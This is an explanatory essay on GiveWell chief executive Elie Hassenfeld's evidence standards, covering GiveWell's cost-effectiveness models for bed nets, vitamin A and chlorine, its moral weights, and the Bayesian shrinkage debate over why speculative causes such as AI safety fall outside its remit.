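# Elie Hassenfeld's evidence standards and why speculative causes fall outside GiveWell

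## Who Hassenfeld is and what he has said about AI risk

Elie Hassenfeld is the co-founder and chief executive of GiveWell, an American nonprofit that researches charitable programmes in poor countries and directs donors' money to those it expects to do the most good per dollar. Its four top charities distribute malaria nets, preventive malaria medicine and vitamin A supplements, or pay families small sums to have their children vaccinated. Researchers have measured the effects of each programme.

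Some charities work to reduce the risk that advanced AI systems cause a catastrophe. Nobody can count the catastrophes this work has prevented, so its supporters argue from estimates of the chance of disaster, the harm it would do, and how much a grant might lower the odds. GiveWell does not recommend these charities, though Hassenfeld has said publicly that advances in AI should concern everyone. When he has explained GiveWell's focus, he has talked mostly about who is best placed to do which work.

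### From a hedge fund to GiveWell

Hassenfeld spent a year after high school studying the Talmud, then took a degree in religion at Columbia University. He told Klein in *What Does It Mean to Give Well?* (2025), a New York Times podcast interview, that the Talmud taught him "how challenging it is to know anything". In 2004 he joined Bridgewater Associates, a hedge fund where staff openly criticised one another's reasoning. Investors there tested trading rules against past prices, and he learned how easily they could fool themselves, because someone who keeps adjusting a rule until it fits the past may end up with one that fails in future.

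In the summer of 2006, Hassenfeld, his colleague Holden Karnofsky and a few others set out to decide where to give a few thousand dollars by the end of the year. Each took a cause, and Hassenfeld chose water in Africa. He rang charities, one of which told him that $20 would provide a child with water for life. He asked whether that meant digging wells, and whether the wells still worked a year later, but the staff could not say. On *Episode 372* (2025) of the investment podcast Rational Reminder, he recalled that a large package arrived about a week later, including an annual report that was almost entirely pictures of children. When Karnofsky asked another organisation how much it spent in each country, it accused him of spying for a rival charity. The two left Bridgewater and started GiveWell as a full-time project in the summer of 2007.

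Hassenfeld describes GiveWell's task as finding ways to "help people as much as possible in low-income countries". For its first couple of years, GiveWell also examined social programmes in New York, where a charter school might cost $1,000 to $2,000 per pupil per year. It estimated that a few thousand dollars could avert the death of a young child overseas, and this difference in cost persuaded the founders to concentrate abroad.

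Hassenfeld recalls raising about $100,000 in GiveWell's first year, mostly from former colleagues, and $35,000 in its second. At a board meeting in 2010, he and the others doubted that GiveWell would survive. In its 2025 metrics year (February 2025 to January 2026), GiveWell (2026) raised $616 million, 49% more than the year before, and directed $427 million to programmes in 32 countries. It estimates from its own models that these programmes will save 86,000 lives. According to GiveWell's *Scaling Our Impact, With Support From a $1 Billion Commitment* (2026), its research team grew from 38 people to 79 in the two years to July 2026, and it expected its grants for the year to approach or exceed $1 billion.

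### Measured effects and argued probabilities

Much of the evidence behind GiveWell's top charities comes from randomized trials. These trials assign a programme by chance and compare people who received it with those who did not. The two groups should be alike on average in everything else, so the programme probably caused any later difference between them. New Incentives, one of the four top charities, pays families in Nigeria to bring children for their vaccines. In a trial that GiveWell supported, the payments raised the share of vaccinated children from roughly 60% to 80%.

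Expected value is a way of comparing options whose results are uncertain. One multiplies the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adds up the products:

EV = p₁v₁ + p₂v₂ + … + pₙvₙ

Suppose one grant will certainly save 100 lives, while another has one chance in 10,000 of saving a million and will otherwise achieve nothing. Both have an expected value of 100 lives. A trial can check the estimate for a grant like the first. The second will almost certainly produce no result, which would hardly show that the odds were wrong, so someone has to argue for the one-in-10,000 figure. Here, a speculative cause is one whose case rests on argued probabilities like this rather than on the measured effects of past programmes.

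Effective altruism includes both kinds of giving. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?* describes it as a philanthropic movement that urges people to donate where they calculate that each dollar will do the most good. The movement began with a strong interest in global poverty and health. Many of its members later adopted longtermism, the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority or, in its strong form, the most important one. If humanity could last for a very long time, a disaster that ended it would destroy far more than the lives of those who died, so even a small cut in the probability of such a disaster has a very large expected value. This argument is one of the main reasons effective altruists worry about AI risk, though a person can also worry about AI for the sake of people alive today.

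GiveWell is older than the effective altruism movement, and Hassenfeld has described his relationship to the movement in different ways. In 2020 he called it a community he was "very proud to be a part of". On the Rational Reminder podcast in 2025 he stressed that GiveWell had never fully adopted effective altruism as an identity. He thought this had helped to protect the organisation when the fraud of Sam Bankman-Fried, a cryptocurrency billionaire and prominent effective altruist, came to light. (Charities that GiveWell recommends had received about $1.5 million linked to him, and GiveWell returned the money to the bankruptcy estate.) Hassenfeld described a set of values that GiveWell held before the movement had a name, so his distance from the label is weak evidence about his view of AI.

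### Open Philanthropy takes the riskier causes

GiveWell's founders first focused on measurable programmes because they lacked experience, not because they had a theory that only such programmes deserve money. In Labenz's *Q&A with Elie Hassenfeld* (2020), a March 2020 interview for the effective altruism conference EA Global, Hassenfeld said that he and Karnofsky had known nothing about charity or international development and so "focused where data was most easily available". The interview also covers a later, broader project on the history of philanthropy, which GiveWell began in order to learn what large donors had achieved. That project became a big part of the work from which Open Philanthropy grew.

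Smith (2026) recounts in *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* that the new venture started inside GiveWell as GiveWell Labs. Karnofsky went on to run Open Philanthropy. Hassenfeld continued to lead GiveWell, but in 2020 he was still helping to set Open Philanthropy's strategy and oversee its work.

Open Philanthropy practised what Karnofsky called hits-based giving, which means funding many projects that will probably fail in the hope that a few succeed enormously, and judging the portfolio as a whole. Cari Tuna, who funds the organisation with her husband Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, told Stanford PACS, Stanford University's centre on philanthropy, that the freedom to take on risk is one of philanthropy's most underused advantages. Open Philanthropy was an early funder of AI safety and helped to start groups including Redwood Research,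 an AI safety nonprofit that it still funds. Alexander Berger, now its chief executive, joined to research global public health and, by Smith's account, was at first a bit sceptical of the attention to AI.

In November 2025 Open Philanthropy renamed itself Coefficient Giving. Karnofsky had already joined the AI company Anthropic, and Fortune (2025) reported that he was working on safety planning there.

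Coefficient Giving kept funding GiveWell's recommendations after the separation. In December 2025 it set aside $175 million for 2026. In July it raised the sum to $1 billion, about as much as GiveWell expected to grant in the whole year. *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell's Recommendations to $1 Billion* (Coefficient Giving, 2026) called the increase a "one-off surge". On 30 November, Reid's *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell's Recommendations for 2027–2028* (2026) announced $1.5 billion for GiveWell's core grantmaking in 2027 and another $2 billion for malaria across 2027 and 2028, which brings the commitments for 2026 to 2028 to $4.5 billion. According to Stan's *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (2026), about half of what Coefficient Giving gives in 2026 goes to GiveWell's recommendations.

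Reid gives two reasons for spending faster. Coefficient Giving expects much more money to flow into global health in the coming years, so it wants to fund the cheapest ways of saving lives before other donors do. Charities also need time to hire staff and expand before they can absorb larger sums. Neither reason involves comparing malaria with AI, and the pledge is not a retreat from speculative causes. In one case the two kinds of giving are linked. In October 2026 the Against Malaria Foundation, one of GiveWell's four top charities, announced in *Coefficient Giving commits future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments* (2026) that it stood to benefit from that equity.

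### His statements on AI and the long-term future

Hassenfeld has said little directly on the subject. In the 2020 interview, Nathan Labenz asked what he thought of effective altruism's shift towards more speculative causes. Hassenfeld listed humanity's long-term future, animal welfare and building the movement itself, and called them "all exceptionally valuable". He was glad that other organisations worked on them, because this let GiveWell concentrate on the area where it could do the most, given its position, culture and comparative advantage.

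Economists use "comparative advantage" to mean the work that a person or organisation gives up least by doing. A group that has spent 13 years learning to assess health programmes may do more good by continuing than by starting again in a field it barely knows, even if that field matters just as much. Hassenfeld gave the example of farm animals, which he said GiveWell was not thinking about "today" because others were and GiveWell did not have much to add. He did not mention AI, but the same reasoning extends to the long-term future, which he had put on the same list. He added that he enjoyed going home from GiveWell to hear the philosopher Toby Ord discuss his new book, *The Precipice*, which is about threats to humanity's survival, including AI.

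Elsewhere in the conversation he said that everything GiveWell does "is focused on the track record of each intervention and charity". He also corrected the idea that it would consider only short-term programmes backed by randomized trials. GiveWell was moving into public health regulation, such as laws on lead paint and alcohol, where useful feedback might not come for years. He said that in this area one has to rely on the best case one can make from what has worked historically. This standard is looser than requiring a trial, and it leaves some room for judgement about things nobody can measure soon. But it still depends on historical evidence, and there is much less of that for an unprecedented catastrophe.

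Hassenfeld addressed AI directly in WIRED in March 2024. He said that advances in AI should concern everyone, himself included, but that he personally could contribute more to people who are suffering now. These remarks are consistent, because the first is about the importance of the problem and the second is about his own usefulness.

Hassenfeld appears to have said little about AI risk in 2025 and 2026. On Rational Reminder he talked about GiveWell's criteria, its mistakes and the weights it uses to compare different kinds of good. In 2026 TIME put him on its TIME100 Philanthropy list, and GiveWell marked the occasion in its *May 2026 Updates* (2026) by asking where a dollar can do the most good. His episodes of GiveWell's own podcast that spring were about raising the incomes of very poor people and about iron supplements (GiveWell, 2026). GiveWell has also started using AI as a tool,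 but that doesn't indicate a view on AI's dangers. *What We Learned from Using AI to Red Team Our Research* (2025) describes how GiveWell staff asked AI models to find weaknesses in six areas of their research. One useful criticism was that better housing might explain some of the fall in deaths that GiveWell credits to bed nets.

His own donations are further, though weak, evidence of his views. In GiveWell's *Staff Members' Personal Donations for Giving Season 2025* (2025), he wrote that his family planned to give 80% of its annual donation to GiveWell's All Grants Fund, 10% to The Humane League, which campaigns for farm animals, and 10% to GiveDirectly, which gives cash to poor people. None was to go to AI safety. He wrote that he had chosen to prioritise human welfare but included The Humane League because he also thought animal welfare important and neglected. He gave no reason for leaving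 out AI, and with only three recipients, he left out most other causes too. Calum Best, GiveWell's chief of staff, wrote in the same post that he had divided a fifth of his giving among groups trying to make AI less risky, so working at GiveWell evidently does not require believing that such donations are a waste.

### Three grounds for leaving a cause out

GiveWell can exclude a cause because it is outside GiveWell's remit, because another organisation covers it, or because GiveWell distrusts the estimates made for it. People who argue about GiveWell and AI often conflate these reasons, which have different consequences for a donor.

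The simplest reason GiveWell doesn't fund AI safety research is that it generally falls outside GiveWell's remit, which is to find ways to help people in low- and middle-income countries. A school programme in New York would be excluded too, however well documented, so exclusion on this ground is not a judgement about the quality of the evidence. Risky projects in global health can still qualify. Hassenfeld wrote in his 2025 donation note that the All Grants Fund may support "more speculative opportunities" with high expected impact.

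Hassenfeld's 2020 argument from the division of labour depends on what other funders are doing. If Coefficient Giving and the other funders of AI safety closed, the argument would be much weaker, and GiveWell would have to ask again whether it had anything to add. The argument also doesn't help donors without special expertise decide where to give. GiveWell's skill in judging health programmes is a reason for GiveWell to keep judging them, but a software engineer with $5,000 to donate has no such skill and can choose between health and AI safety on their merits.

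Distrust of the estimates has the broadest implications. If multiplying a tiny probability by an enormous benefit is an unreliable guide, it is unreliable for every donor who uses it, and an AI safety funder whose case depends on that calculation has to answer the objection. Hassenfeld spoke directly about the long-term future and about AI in 2020 and 2024, but he did not give this as his reason for working on something else in either year.

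## How GiveWell turns trial evidence into a cost-effectiveness estimate

GiveWell's estimates for health programmes also multiply uncertain numbers, but researchers have measured many of those numbers and can measure them again. The calculation starts with the effect that trials found. Staff reduce this effect if they doubt the trials, and adjust it for the places where the charity works now. They then account for the cost of reaching each person and for what other funders would have done anyway. Finally, they convert the benefits into a common unit so they can compare the programme with others and with GiveWell's minimum standard for funding.

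### A bed-net grant, worked through

A malaria net costs about $6 to provide, but GiveWell estimates that saving a life takes several thousand dollars' worth of nets. In 2024, WIRED printed a calculation for Guinea that explains the difference.

| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| Nets that $5,000 buys | 1,326 |
| Nets that people actually use (63%) | about 835 |
| People covered, at two per net | about 1,670 |
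| Deaths averted per year | 0.6 |
| Deaths averted over just over two years | 1.3 |
| Deaths averted after allowing for other funders | about 1 |

The evidence that nets work is very strong. Hassenfeld told Rational Reminder that more than 20 randomized trials show that nets reduce malaria, and that several studies measured deaths directly. But few of the people sleeping under a net would have died without it. In Guinea, nets avert one death a year for roughly every 2,800 people they cover. Hassenfeld put a child's risk of dying of malaria at around 0.5% to 1% a year. He added that nets prevent only about half of cases, because mosquitoes also bite people outdoors, nets tear, and some mosquitoes resist the insecticide. People who estimate a much lower cost per life saved have often assumed that everything goes right.

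The last row of the table adjusts for displacement, which happens when a GiveWell grant leads another funder to spend its money elsewhere. In a 2022 podcast interview, Clearer Thinking's *Why it's so hard to have confidence that charities are doing good*, Hassenfeld guessed that each dollar GiveWell directed to malaria displaced 40 to 50 cents of other funders' malaria money, mainly from the Global Fund, which many governments pay into, and the US President's Malaria Initiative. The Guinea estimate falls by less than 40%, which makes sense if the displaced money still does some good. For example, if 45 cents of each dollar moved to work half as useful, the loss would be 22.5%, and 1.3 lives would become 1.0.

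The Guinea figures are a 2024 illustration for one country. GiveWell's *Our Top Charities* (2025) gives the average cost per life saved for grants made from 2022 to 2024: $5,500 for nets, $4,500 for vaccine incentives, $4,000 for preventive malaria medicine and $3,500 for vitamin A supplements.

### Why trials did not settle the case for vitamin A

Many trials have also tested vitamin A supplements, but their results disagree. On Clearer Thinking, Hassenfeld described about seven trials from the 1980s and 1990s in which supplements cut child mortality by 25%, followed by a very large trial in India that found no effect. He warned that he was speaking from memory, and GiveWell's reports differ on some details. GiveWell's *Vitamin A Supplementation* (2017) cites a pooled analysis of the older trials that found a 24% reduction. Hassenfeld recalled the Indian trial, DEVTA, as half the size of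 the earlier trials combined, but it had four times as many participants as they did. DEVTA found a 4% reduction in deaths, which was small enough to be due to chance.

In an early discussion of the conflict, GiveWell noted that combining DEVTA with 17 older trials gave a reduction in child mortality of about 12%. That average is a poor guide if the true effect varies from place to place. Supplements may do less where fewer children lack vitamin A, or where fewer die of the infections it helps them fight, so the right figure for a district in Nigeria would depend on conditions there.

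GiveWell therefore adjusts the trial result for what its model glossary terms "internal validity" (the possibility that trials misstate the effect on the people they studied) and "external validity" (differences between those people and the ones a programme serves now). Helen Keller Intl, which runs the vitamin A programme among GiveWell's top charities, described an earlier version of the model that cut the effect by 66% for local conditions and by a further 20% for doubtful evidence. Together these cuts would turn a 24% reduction into about 6.5% (0.24 × 0.34 × 0.80). The estimate ranges from 3% to 10% by location in GiveWell's *Helen Keller International — Vitamin A Supplementation*, which covers grants from 2024.

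GiveWell has since rebuilt much of this work. In the March 2026 GiveWell podcast episode *Scrutinizing One of Our Longest-Funded Programs*, researcher Stephan Guyenet told Hassenfeld that GiveWell now starts from 11 large trials with an average reduction of 19%. Its final estimates range from 1% to 11% depending on the location, with a median of 4%. Most of the drop comes from changed conditions. Supplements seem mainly to prevent deaths from diarrhoea and measles, and vaccination has made measles much rarer. The trials also gave a dose every five months on average, while the programmes GiveWell funds give one every six. A dose lasts about four months in the body, and allowing for the longer gap lowered the estimate by 17%.

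Two researchers, Rafe Meager and Witold Wiecek, found statistical signs that disappointing vitamin A trials had gone unpublished, which also lowered the estimate, by nearly half. GiveWell responded by using only large trials designed to measure deaths, which would have been hard to hide, and by asking two scientists who had worked on such trials whether they knew of any unpublished ones. Both were confident there were none, so GiveWell no longer makes a deduction for this. That seems reasonable, though it relies heavily on two people's knowledge of the field.

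The adjustments greatly change the estimated cost of saving a life. Suppose one in 100 young children dies each year and supplements cost $2 per child. Saving a life would then cost about $1,050 if supplements cut deaths by 19%, and $5,000 if they cut deaths by 4%. GiveWell's estimates range from $1,000 to $8,500 depending on location, so it now chooses individual countries and regions to fund. Its information about those places can be poor. A 2021 survey in Nigeria found that 54% of young children lacked vitamin A by one biological marker and 1.2% by another, and the experts GiveWell consulted could not say how to combine the two results.

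A new trial would be the best way to find out how well supplements work today. But deaths have become rarer, so in most places a trial would need more than a million children to detect the effect GiveWell expects. GiveWell also thinks it would be wrong to take supplements away from children who now receive them to create a comparison group.

### A reversal on chlorine

New evidence can also raise an estimate. Dispensers for Safe Water puts chlorine dispensers beside wells and springs so people can treat water as they collect it. GiveWell did not recommend the programme at first, but later spent tens of millions of dollars on it. Hassenfeld discussed the change in a podcast interview, *Elie Hassenfeld on two big-picture critiques of GiveWell’s approach* (Wiblin and Harris, 2023). The economist Michael Kremer had pooled data from many water treatment studies, some of it not yet public, and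 found a large effect on child deaths that the individual studies had not shown.

This can happen because deaths are rare. Suppose researchers run 20 trials, each comparing 1,000 children who get treated water with 1,000 who don't, and the treatment cuts deaths from ten to eight in each trial. Researchers couldn't tell that difference from luck in any single trial. Across all 20, they would count 200 deaths without treatment and 160 with it, which is much harder to dismiss as luck.

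Hassenfeld said that GiveWell had also assessed the programme too narrowly. Diarrhoea can leave a child malnourished and more likely to die of another infection, so counting only deaths from diarrhoea misses part of the benefit. He thought outside experts might have pointed this out in 2019 if GiveWell had consulted them more, and GiveWell has since shown its estimates for other programmes to outsiders.

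The effect still depends on whether people use the chlorine. Hassenfeld told Rational Reminder that only about half of people used it in a water programme he had visited in Kenya. Staff checked this partly by comparing shades of pink in two vials, which struck him as very prone to error. He thought a more reliable digital device cost about $100, and buying one for every team would have left less money for chlorine.

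### Comparing a life with an income

GiveWell compares different goods, such as saving a child's life and doubling poor families' incomes, by assigning each a number called a moral weight. No trial can show what these weights should be. GiveWell (2025) assigns a value of 1 to doubling one person's consumption, meaning the goods and services they use, for a year. It assigns 84 to averting the death of a newborn, 134 for a five-year-old, 86 for a 40-year-old, and 12 for someone over 80.

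GiveWell bases its values for illness on the disability-adjusted life year (DALY), which counts years of life lost and years lived in poor health on one scale. Each year of poor health counts as a fraction between 0 (full health) and 1 (death), depending on the condition's severity. GiveWell uses 0.237 for clubfoot, a condition present from birth that causes pain and makes walking difficult, and gives 2.3 units for each full year of healthy life gained. Correcting clubfoot in 100 children for 50 years each is therefore worth 100 × 0.237 × 50 × 2.3, or about 2,725 units.

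GiveWell adjusts DALYs when valuing deaths. A one-year-old has more years left than a five-year-old, so counting lost years would make the younger child's death the greater loss. Hassenfeld said on Clearer Thinking that many people, though not everyone at GiveWell, feel the opposite about the very young, and GiveWell's weights reflect that view.

The weights were originally the opinions of GiveWell's staff, who in early 2019 gave a child's death a weight of 48 and an adult's a weight of 85. That year GiveWell paid the research organisation IDinsight to survey about 2,000 poor people in Kenya and Ghana. Respondents valued saving lives more, relative to income, than the staff had, and valued young children's lives above adults'. GiveWell then set both weights at 100. In 2020 it asked about 70 of its largest donors to compare deaths at different ages, and their answers count for 60% of how the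 current weights vary by age. GiveWell acknowledges that these donors know little about the lives of the people its grants affect.

Hassenfeld also lists studies of the value of a statistical life, which estimate how much money people want in return for a small extra risk of death. Some staff consulted this research when choosing their own weights. But GiveWell says on its 2025 page that it has not reviewed the growing number of such studies from poorer countries or incorporated them into its weights.

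More surveys may not help much. IDinsight tried again in Kenya in 2025, using new techniques to get realistic answers, but the results hardly changed. IDinsight's *Advancing the measurement of beneficiary preferences through updated methods* reports that about a quarter of respondents said no number of cash transfers would persuade them to give up saving one more child. Taken literally, that answer implies that a life has infinite value, so any average depends on how researchers treat such answers.

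Hassenfeld told Rational Reminder that moral weights were the part of GiveWell's work where people should most expect to disagree. He has said that "there is no right answer" to the questions they raise.

### The cash benchmark and the funding bar

GiveWell expresses its estimates as multiples of cash, meaning how much good a programme does per dollar compared with giving the money directly to very poor people. GiveWell (2026) calculates the value of cash for someone living on $2.15 a day, counting only the extra consumption the money pays for, and gets about 0.003 units of value per dollar.

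Until November 2025, GiveWell based its benchmark on GiveDirectly's main cash programme. By 2024, GiveWell had concluded that the programme was three to four times as cost-effective as it had thought (GiveDirectly, 2024). GiveWell kept the benchmark near its old value but stopped tying it to GiveDirectly, so the programme now scores three to four times the benchmark. The funding bar, the minimum cost-effectiveness for a grant, was six times the benchmark as of May 2026, down from eight times in November 2025 (GiveWell, 2025). GiveWell can lower the bar when it expects to have more money to give.

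GiveWell's *Apples, Oranges, and Outcomes* (2025) estimates, very roughly, that $10,000 could correct clubfoot in eight children or stop two from dying of malaria. GiveWell counts a lifetime of clubfoot averted as 30 units and a young child's death from malaria averted as 116, so the totals are 240 units for clubfoot and 232 for malaria. The same money would produce about 30 units at the cash benchmark. Counting only these benefits, both programmes do roughly eight times as much good as cash and clear the bar.

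Changing the weights can change which programmes rank highest. GiveWell calculates that if it doubled the value it places on consumption, an income programme now rated six times as cost-effective as cash would rise to 12 times. A life-saving programme now rated at ten times would also rise to 12, because healthier children tend to earn more as adults. GiveWell's latest published vitamin A grant to Helen Keller Intl has a larger margin, at 25 times the benchmark.

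### The case for measuring wellbeing

The Happier Lives Institute, a research group that compares charities by their effect on people's happiness, wants GiveWell to use a different unit, the wellbeing-adjusted life year, or WELLBY. One WELLBY is a one-point rise in a person's life satisfaction, on a scale of about ten points, for one year. The institute argues that health and income matter because they make lives go better, so researchers should compare programmes by their measured effect on how people feel about their lives. GiveWell would then no longer need separate weights for each kind of benefit.

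The value of saving a life would depend on how satisfied the person was and on the "neutral point", where the good and bad in a life cancel out. In Wiblin's example, the neutral point is 3, so saving someone who would rate their life 4 out of 10 gains one point for each year they live, the same as raising another person's satisfaction by one point for that long. If the neutral point were 2, saving that life would be worth twice as much. Many people at risk of malaria report low satisfaction, so the institute prioritizes improving lives over extending them more than GiveWell does.

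Hassenfeld agreed that wellbeing matters and said he would like GiveWell to take it into account. But he called measures of wellbeing "squishier" than a count of deaths, and noted that some donors would not accept them as a way to judge what is good. He was most uneasy about the value of saving lives, because the argument seemed to imply that a great many poor people would choose death over living. He thought this might be true but found it so counterintuitive that he wanted to hear from the people themselves first.

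GiveWell has used the institute's unit, the WELLBY, in one comparison. It estimated that StrongMinds, a charity that provides psychotherapy, produces 17 WELLBYs per $1,000, while insecticide-treated nets produce 70. This suggests that changing the unit would not be enough to put therapy ahead of nets, although the figure for nets depends on a contested neutral point.

The institute still disagrees with GiveWell. In the *EA Organization Updates thread* (2026), it recommended charities working on mental health, malnutrition and lead exposure, and announced a talk that called wellbeing effective altruism's "missing metric". Its method avoids asking people to trade a child's life for cash, which many of IDinsight's respondents refused to do. But someone still has to choose the neutral point, which is as much a moral judgement as GiveWell's weights.

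### How far Hassenfeld trusts the numbers

Hassenfeld said on Clearer Thinking that GiveWell's cost-effectiveness estimates made up "80% plus of the case" for programmes such as malaria prevention. But they are too rough to settle close decisions. If one charity seemed to save a life for $4,900 and another for $5,100, he told Rational Reminder, GiveWell would treat them as equal and decide on other grounds. GiveWell warns readers not to take its estimates literally and uses them mainly to judge whether a programme is cost-effective enough to fund.

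When Spencer Greenberg, host of Clearer Thinking, asked whether quantification sometimes goes too far, Hassenfeld said it "definitely" does. GiveWell tries to guard against this by comparing a complicated model with a very simple one, and by asking whether it would still make the grant without the numbers. Hassenfeld also allowed that someone could argue the estimates miss 80% of what matters. He did not think betting on talented people or innovation was obviously worse than GiveWell's approach.

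GiveWell's moral weights can also limit what it learns. Because the weights favour health, GiveWell had spent little time studying programmes that raise incomes, and so had few chances to discover that some were better than it thought. In 2025 Hassenfeld said GiveWell would direct some money to these programmes even though they might not compete under its current weights.

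## Why GiveWell distrusts small chances of enormous benefit

Hassenfeld told Clearer Thinking in 2022 that GiveWell tries to maximise expected value, so it would treat a 10% chance of 100 units of good as equal to a certain 10. Greenberg asked why GiveWell didn't then make more bets with a 1% chance of doing enormous good. Hassenfeld answered that GiveWell's comparative advantage was in grants with, loosely, more than a 25% chance of impact, though no rule stopped it from considering stranger opportunities. But its staff tend to be sceptical, and are less likely than others to believe in "the 1% chance of big impact".

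These positions are compatible. Few people can tell a 1% chance from a 0.01% chance by judgement alone, and a bet with the smaller chance is worth only a hundredth as much.

### Why first estimates fall

In Hassenfeld's experience, GiveWell's estimate of how good a programme is after a week of looking at it is almost always much higher than its estimate three months later. If someone told him they had found a programme eight times as good as GiveWell's current recommendations, he would expect the figure to come down.

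For example, he noted that roughly half of the children who die before the age of five die in their first month, before many vaccination programmes start. Someone who applies a vaccine's effect to all deaths under five will therefore count about twice as many lives as the programme could save. Hassenfeld also recalled a report that, because of a spreadsheet error, put the cost of one kind of deworming at about $3.41 per DALY when the correct figure was $341, although other mistakes in the report partly offset this one.

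Greenberg suggested that even putting chlorine beside a well might involve 50 hidden steps. For example, people may stop using a dispenser when it runs out and not go back once someone refills it. Hassenfeld agreed, and said that quick estimates tend to assume every step will work. If 50 independent steps each had a 98% chance of success, there would be about a 36% chance that all of them succeed. At 95% each, the chance would be about 8%.

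Real programmes often do better than this arithmetic implies, and Hassenfeld thought that failures usually reduce a charity's benefits without wiping them out. He also wondered why good surprises were so rare. Perhaps GiveWell misses them because it doesn't look for unexpected benefits after making a grant. If so, its record of falling estimates partly reflects its methods, and a funder who searched for big successes might have a different record.

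### Bets that nobody can score

Venture capitalists accept that most start-ups fail, because one success like Google can cover the losses on the rest. Hassenfeld said he would love to give $1 million to each of 25 projects and then support the ones that succeeded. But a charity funder may need an expensive study to learn whether a grant helped anyone, while an investor can see which companies succeeded.

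Suppose a funder makes 100 grants of $1 million, of which 99 do one unit of good each and one does 1,000, for a total of 1,099 units. If the funder could tell which grant did 1,000, putting the next $100 million into it might produce 100,000 units. Otherwise the funder has to support all 100 again, for another 1,099 units. That is still 11 times what 100 ordinary grants would achieve. Greenberg made roughly this point when he pressed Hassenfeld on the issue. Poor feedback makes long shots less valuable, but some may still be worth funding.

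Companies face a similar choice when they test changes to their products. *A/B Testing with Fat Tails* (Azevedo, Deng and colleagues, 2020) found that a company should run many small experiments instead of a few big ones if most of the gains come from rare, very large successes. But the company gets a measurement from each experiment, while a funder often gets none from a charitable grant.

GiveWell has backed unproven programmes when a study could later test whether they worked. It gave New Incentives, now a top charity, $100,000 to start up in 2014. It also helped launch No Lean Season, which encouraged people in rural Bangladesh to look for work in cities when there was none at home. No Lean Season closed after further studies found that it wasn't raising incomes.

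### Shrinking an unreliable estimate

Karnofsky set out a formal argument for this kind of scepticism in GiveWell's *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011). He compared a restaurant that has three reviews averaging five stars with one that has 200 averaging 4.75. Most people would trust the second rating more. A beer-rating website accounted for this by giving every beer ten imaginary reviews at the site's average, 3.66. Under that rule the first restaurant would score 3.97 and the second 4.70.

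Karnofsky wanted donors to treat charity estimates in the same way. They should start with a prior, meaning what they believed about a programme's value before seeing the estimate, and pull the estimate back towards it. This is called shrinkage, and it should be stronger for less reliable estimates. His model assumes that both the prior and the errors follow a normal distribution, or bell curve, in which values far from the middle are extremely rare. Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic, worked out the mathematics:

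adjusted value = m + (x − m) × s² / (s² + e²)

Here x is the estimate, m is the mean of the prior, s is the prior's standard deviation (a measure of spread), and e is the standard deviation of the estimate's error. Suppose m and s are both 1, so a typical programme does one unit of good per dollar.

| Estimate | Standard deviation of error | Adjusted value |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 5.5 |
| 10 | 10 | 1.09 |
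| 1,000 | 1,000 | 1.001 |

After adjustment, the estimate of 1,000 is lower than both estimates of 10 because its error is so much larger. In the comments on a follow-up GiveWell post, *Maximizing cost-effectiveness via critical inquiry*, Toby Ord doubted that errors grow in proportion to the estimate. Karnofsky replied that when a calculation is rough, a higher estimate barely changes the chance that the programme is really no better than average. Halving the error to 500 would raise the adjusted value only to 1.004. But if the error grew with the square root of the estimate, it would be about 32, and the adjusted value would be about 2.

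Karnofsky also applied the model to a thought experiment called Pascal's Mugging, in which a stranger threatens to use magic powers to harm a vast number of people unless you hand over a few dollars. Even if you assume a 99.99% chance that the stranger is lying, the stranger can name a number of victims large enough to make paying look worthwhile. In Karnofsky's model, the more extravagant an unsupported claim is, the less reliable its estimate is and the less weight it gets.

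More evidence reduces the shrinkage. Four independent estimates of 10, each with an error of 10, would raise the adjusted value from 1.09 to 1.35, and a hundred would raise it to 5.5. Calculations that share assumptions are not independent, so Karnofsky recommended checking a charity's claims from as many angles as possible. He said that GiveWell's staff broadly shared his conclusions but that the formal model was his own.

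### The best-looking option usually disappoints

Comparing many programmes creates a further problem, known as the optimizer's curse. A funder who picks the highest estimate tends to pick the one with the largest upward error. If 100 programmes each do exactly one unit of good, and the errors in their estimates have a standard deviation of 5, the highest estimate will be about 13.5 on average, even though none of the estimates is biased.

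Hassenfeld agreed when Greenberg described this effect. It can also occur in randomized trials. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues, 2026) reports that when companies launch the product changes that did best in randomized tests, the estimated effects are often too high.

Noah Haber, a winner of GiveWell's contest for criticism of its work, argued that GiveWell was exposed to the curse. He suggested ranking programmes by a cautious figure, such as the 20th percentile of the possible results. Adam Salisbury, a GiveWell researcher, replied in December 2023 that staff already reduce inputs they doubt, so Haber's rule would over-correct. He acknowledged that GiveWell usually can't check whether its reductions are right, because it never observes the true values. Haber's rule would also conflict with what Hassenfeld told Greenberg, because the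 20th percentile of a 10% chance of 100 is zero, so the rule would treat that bet as worthless.

### What if enormous successes are not so rare?

Karnofsky's use of the bell curve drew the main technical objection. Carl Shulman, who researches threats to humanity's survival, pointed out in 2011 that under a normal prior, the chance of a programme being seven standard deviations above the mean is one in hundreds of billions. Someone with that prior could never accept that smallpox vaccination did far more good than a typical charity, however strong the evidence.

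A distribution with fatter tails gives extreme values more probability. *A Decision Theoretic Approach to A/B Testing* (2017) explains that, in online experiments, a very high estimate is more likely to reflect a very high true value if extreme true values are more common than extreme errors. Such an estimate should therefore shrink much less.

*Bayesian Adjustment Does Not Defeat Existential Risk Charity*, a response to Karnofsky, argues that shrinking estimates toward a prior can rule out charities working on human extinction only if the prior treats very large returns as virtually impossible, and that experience doesn't support such a prior. One of its examples shows how much the prior matters. An invention has about an even chance of being worth 0 or 1, and one chance in 10,000 of being worth 100. An analysis finds the right value half of the time and otherwise picks one of the three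 at random. If the analysis gives 100, the invention's expected value rises only from 0.51 to 0.54. But if the prior chance of 100 were one in 100, the same result would raise the expected value from 1.5 to about 4.4.

Karnofsky accepted that a normal prior on lives saved was unreasonable, but thought his conclusions would hold under most alternatives. He thought the crucial question was whether the chance of having at least a given impact falls faster than the impact rises. If a tenfold larger impact is a hundred times less likely, the largest possible impacts add little to the expected value, but if it is only five times less likely, they account for most of it. He said he had not proved that his conclusions depended on this condition.

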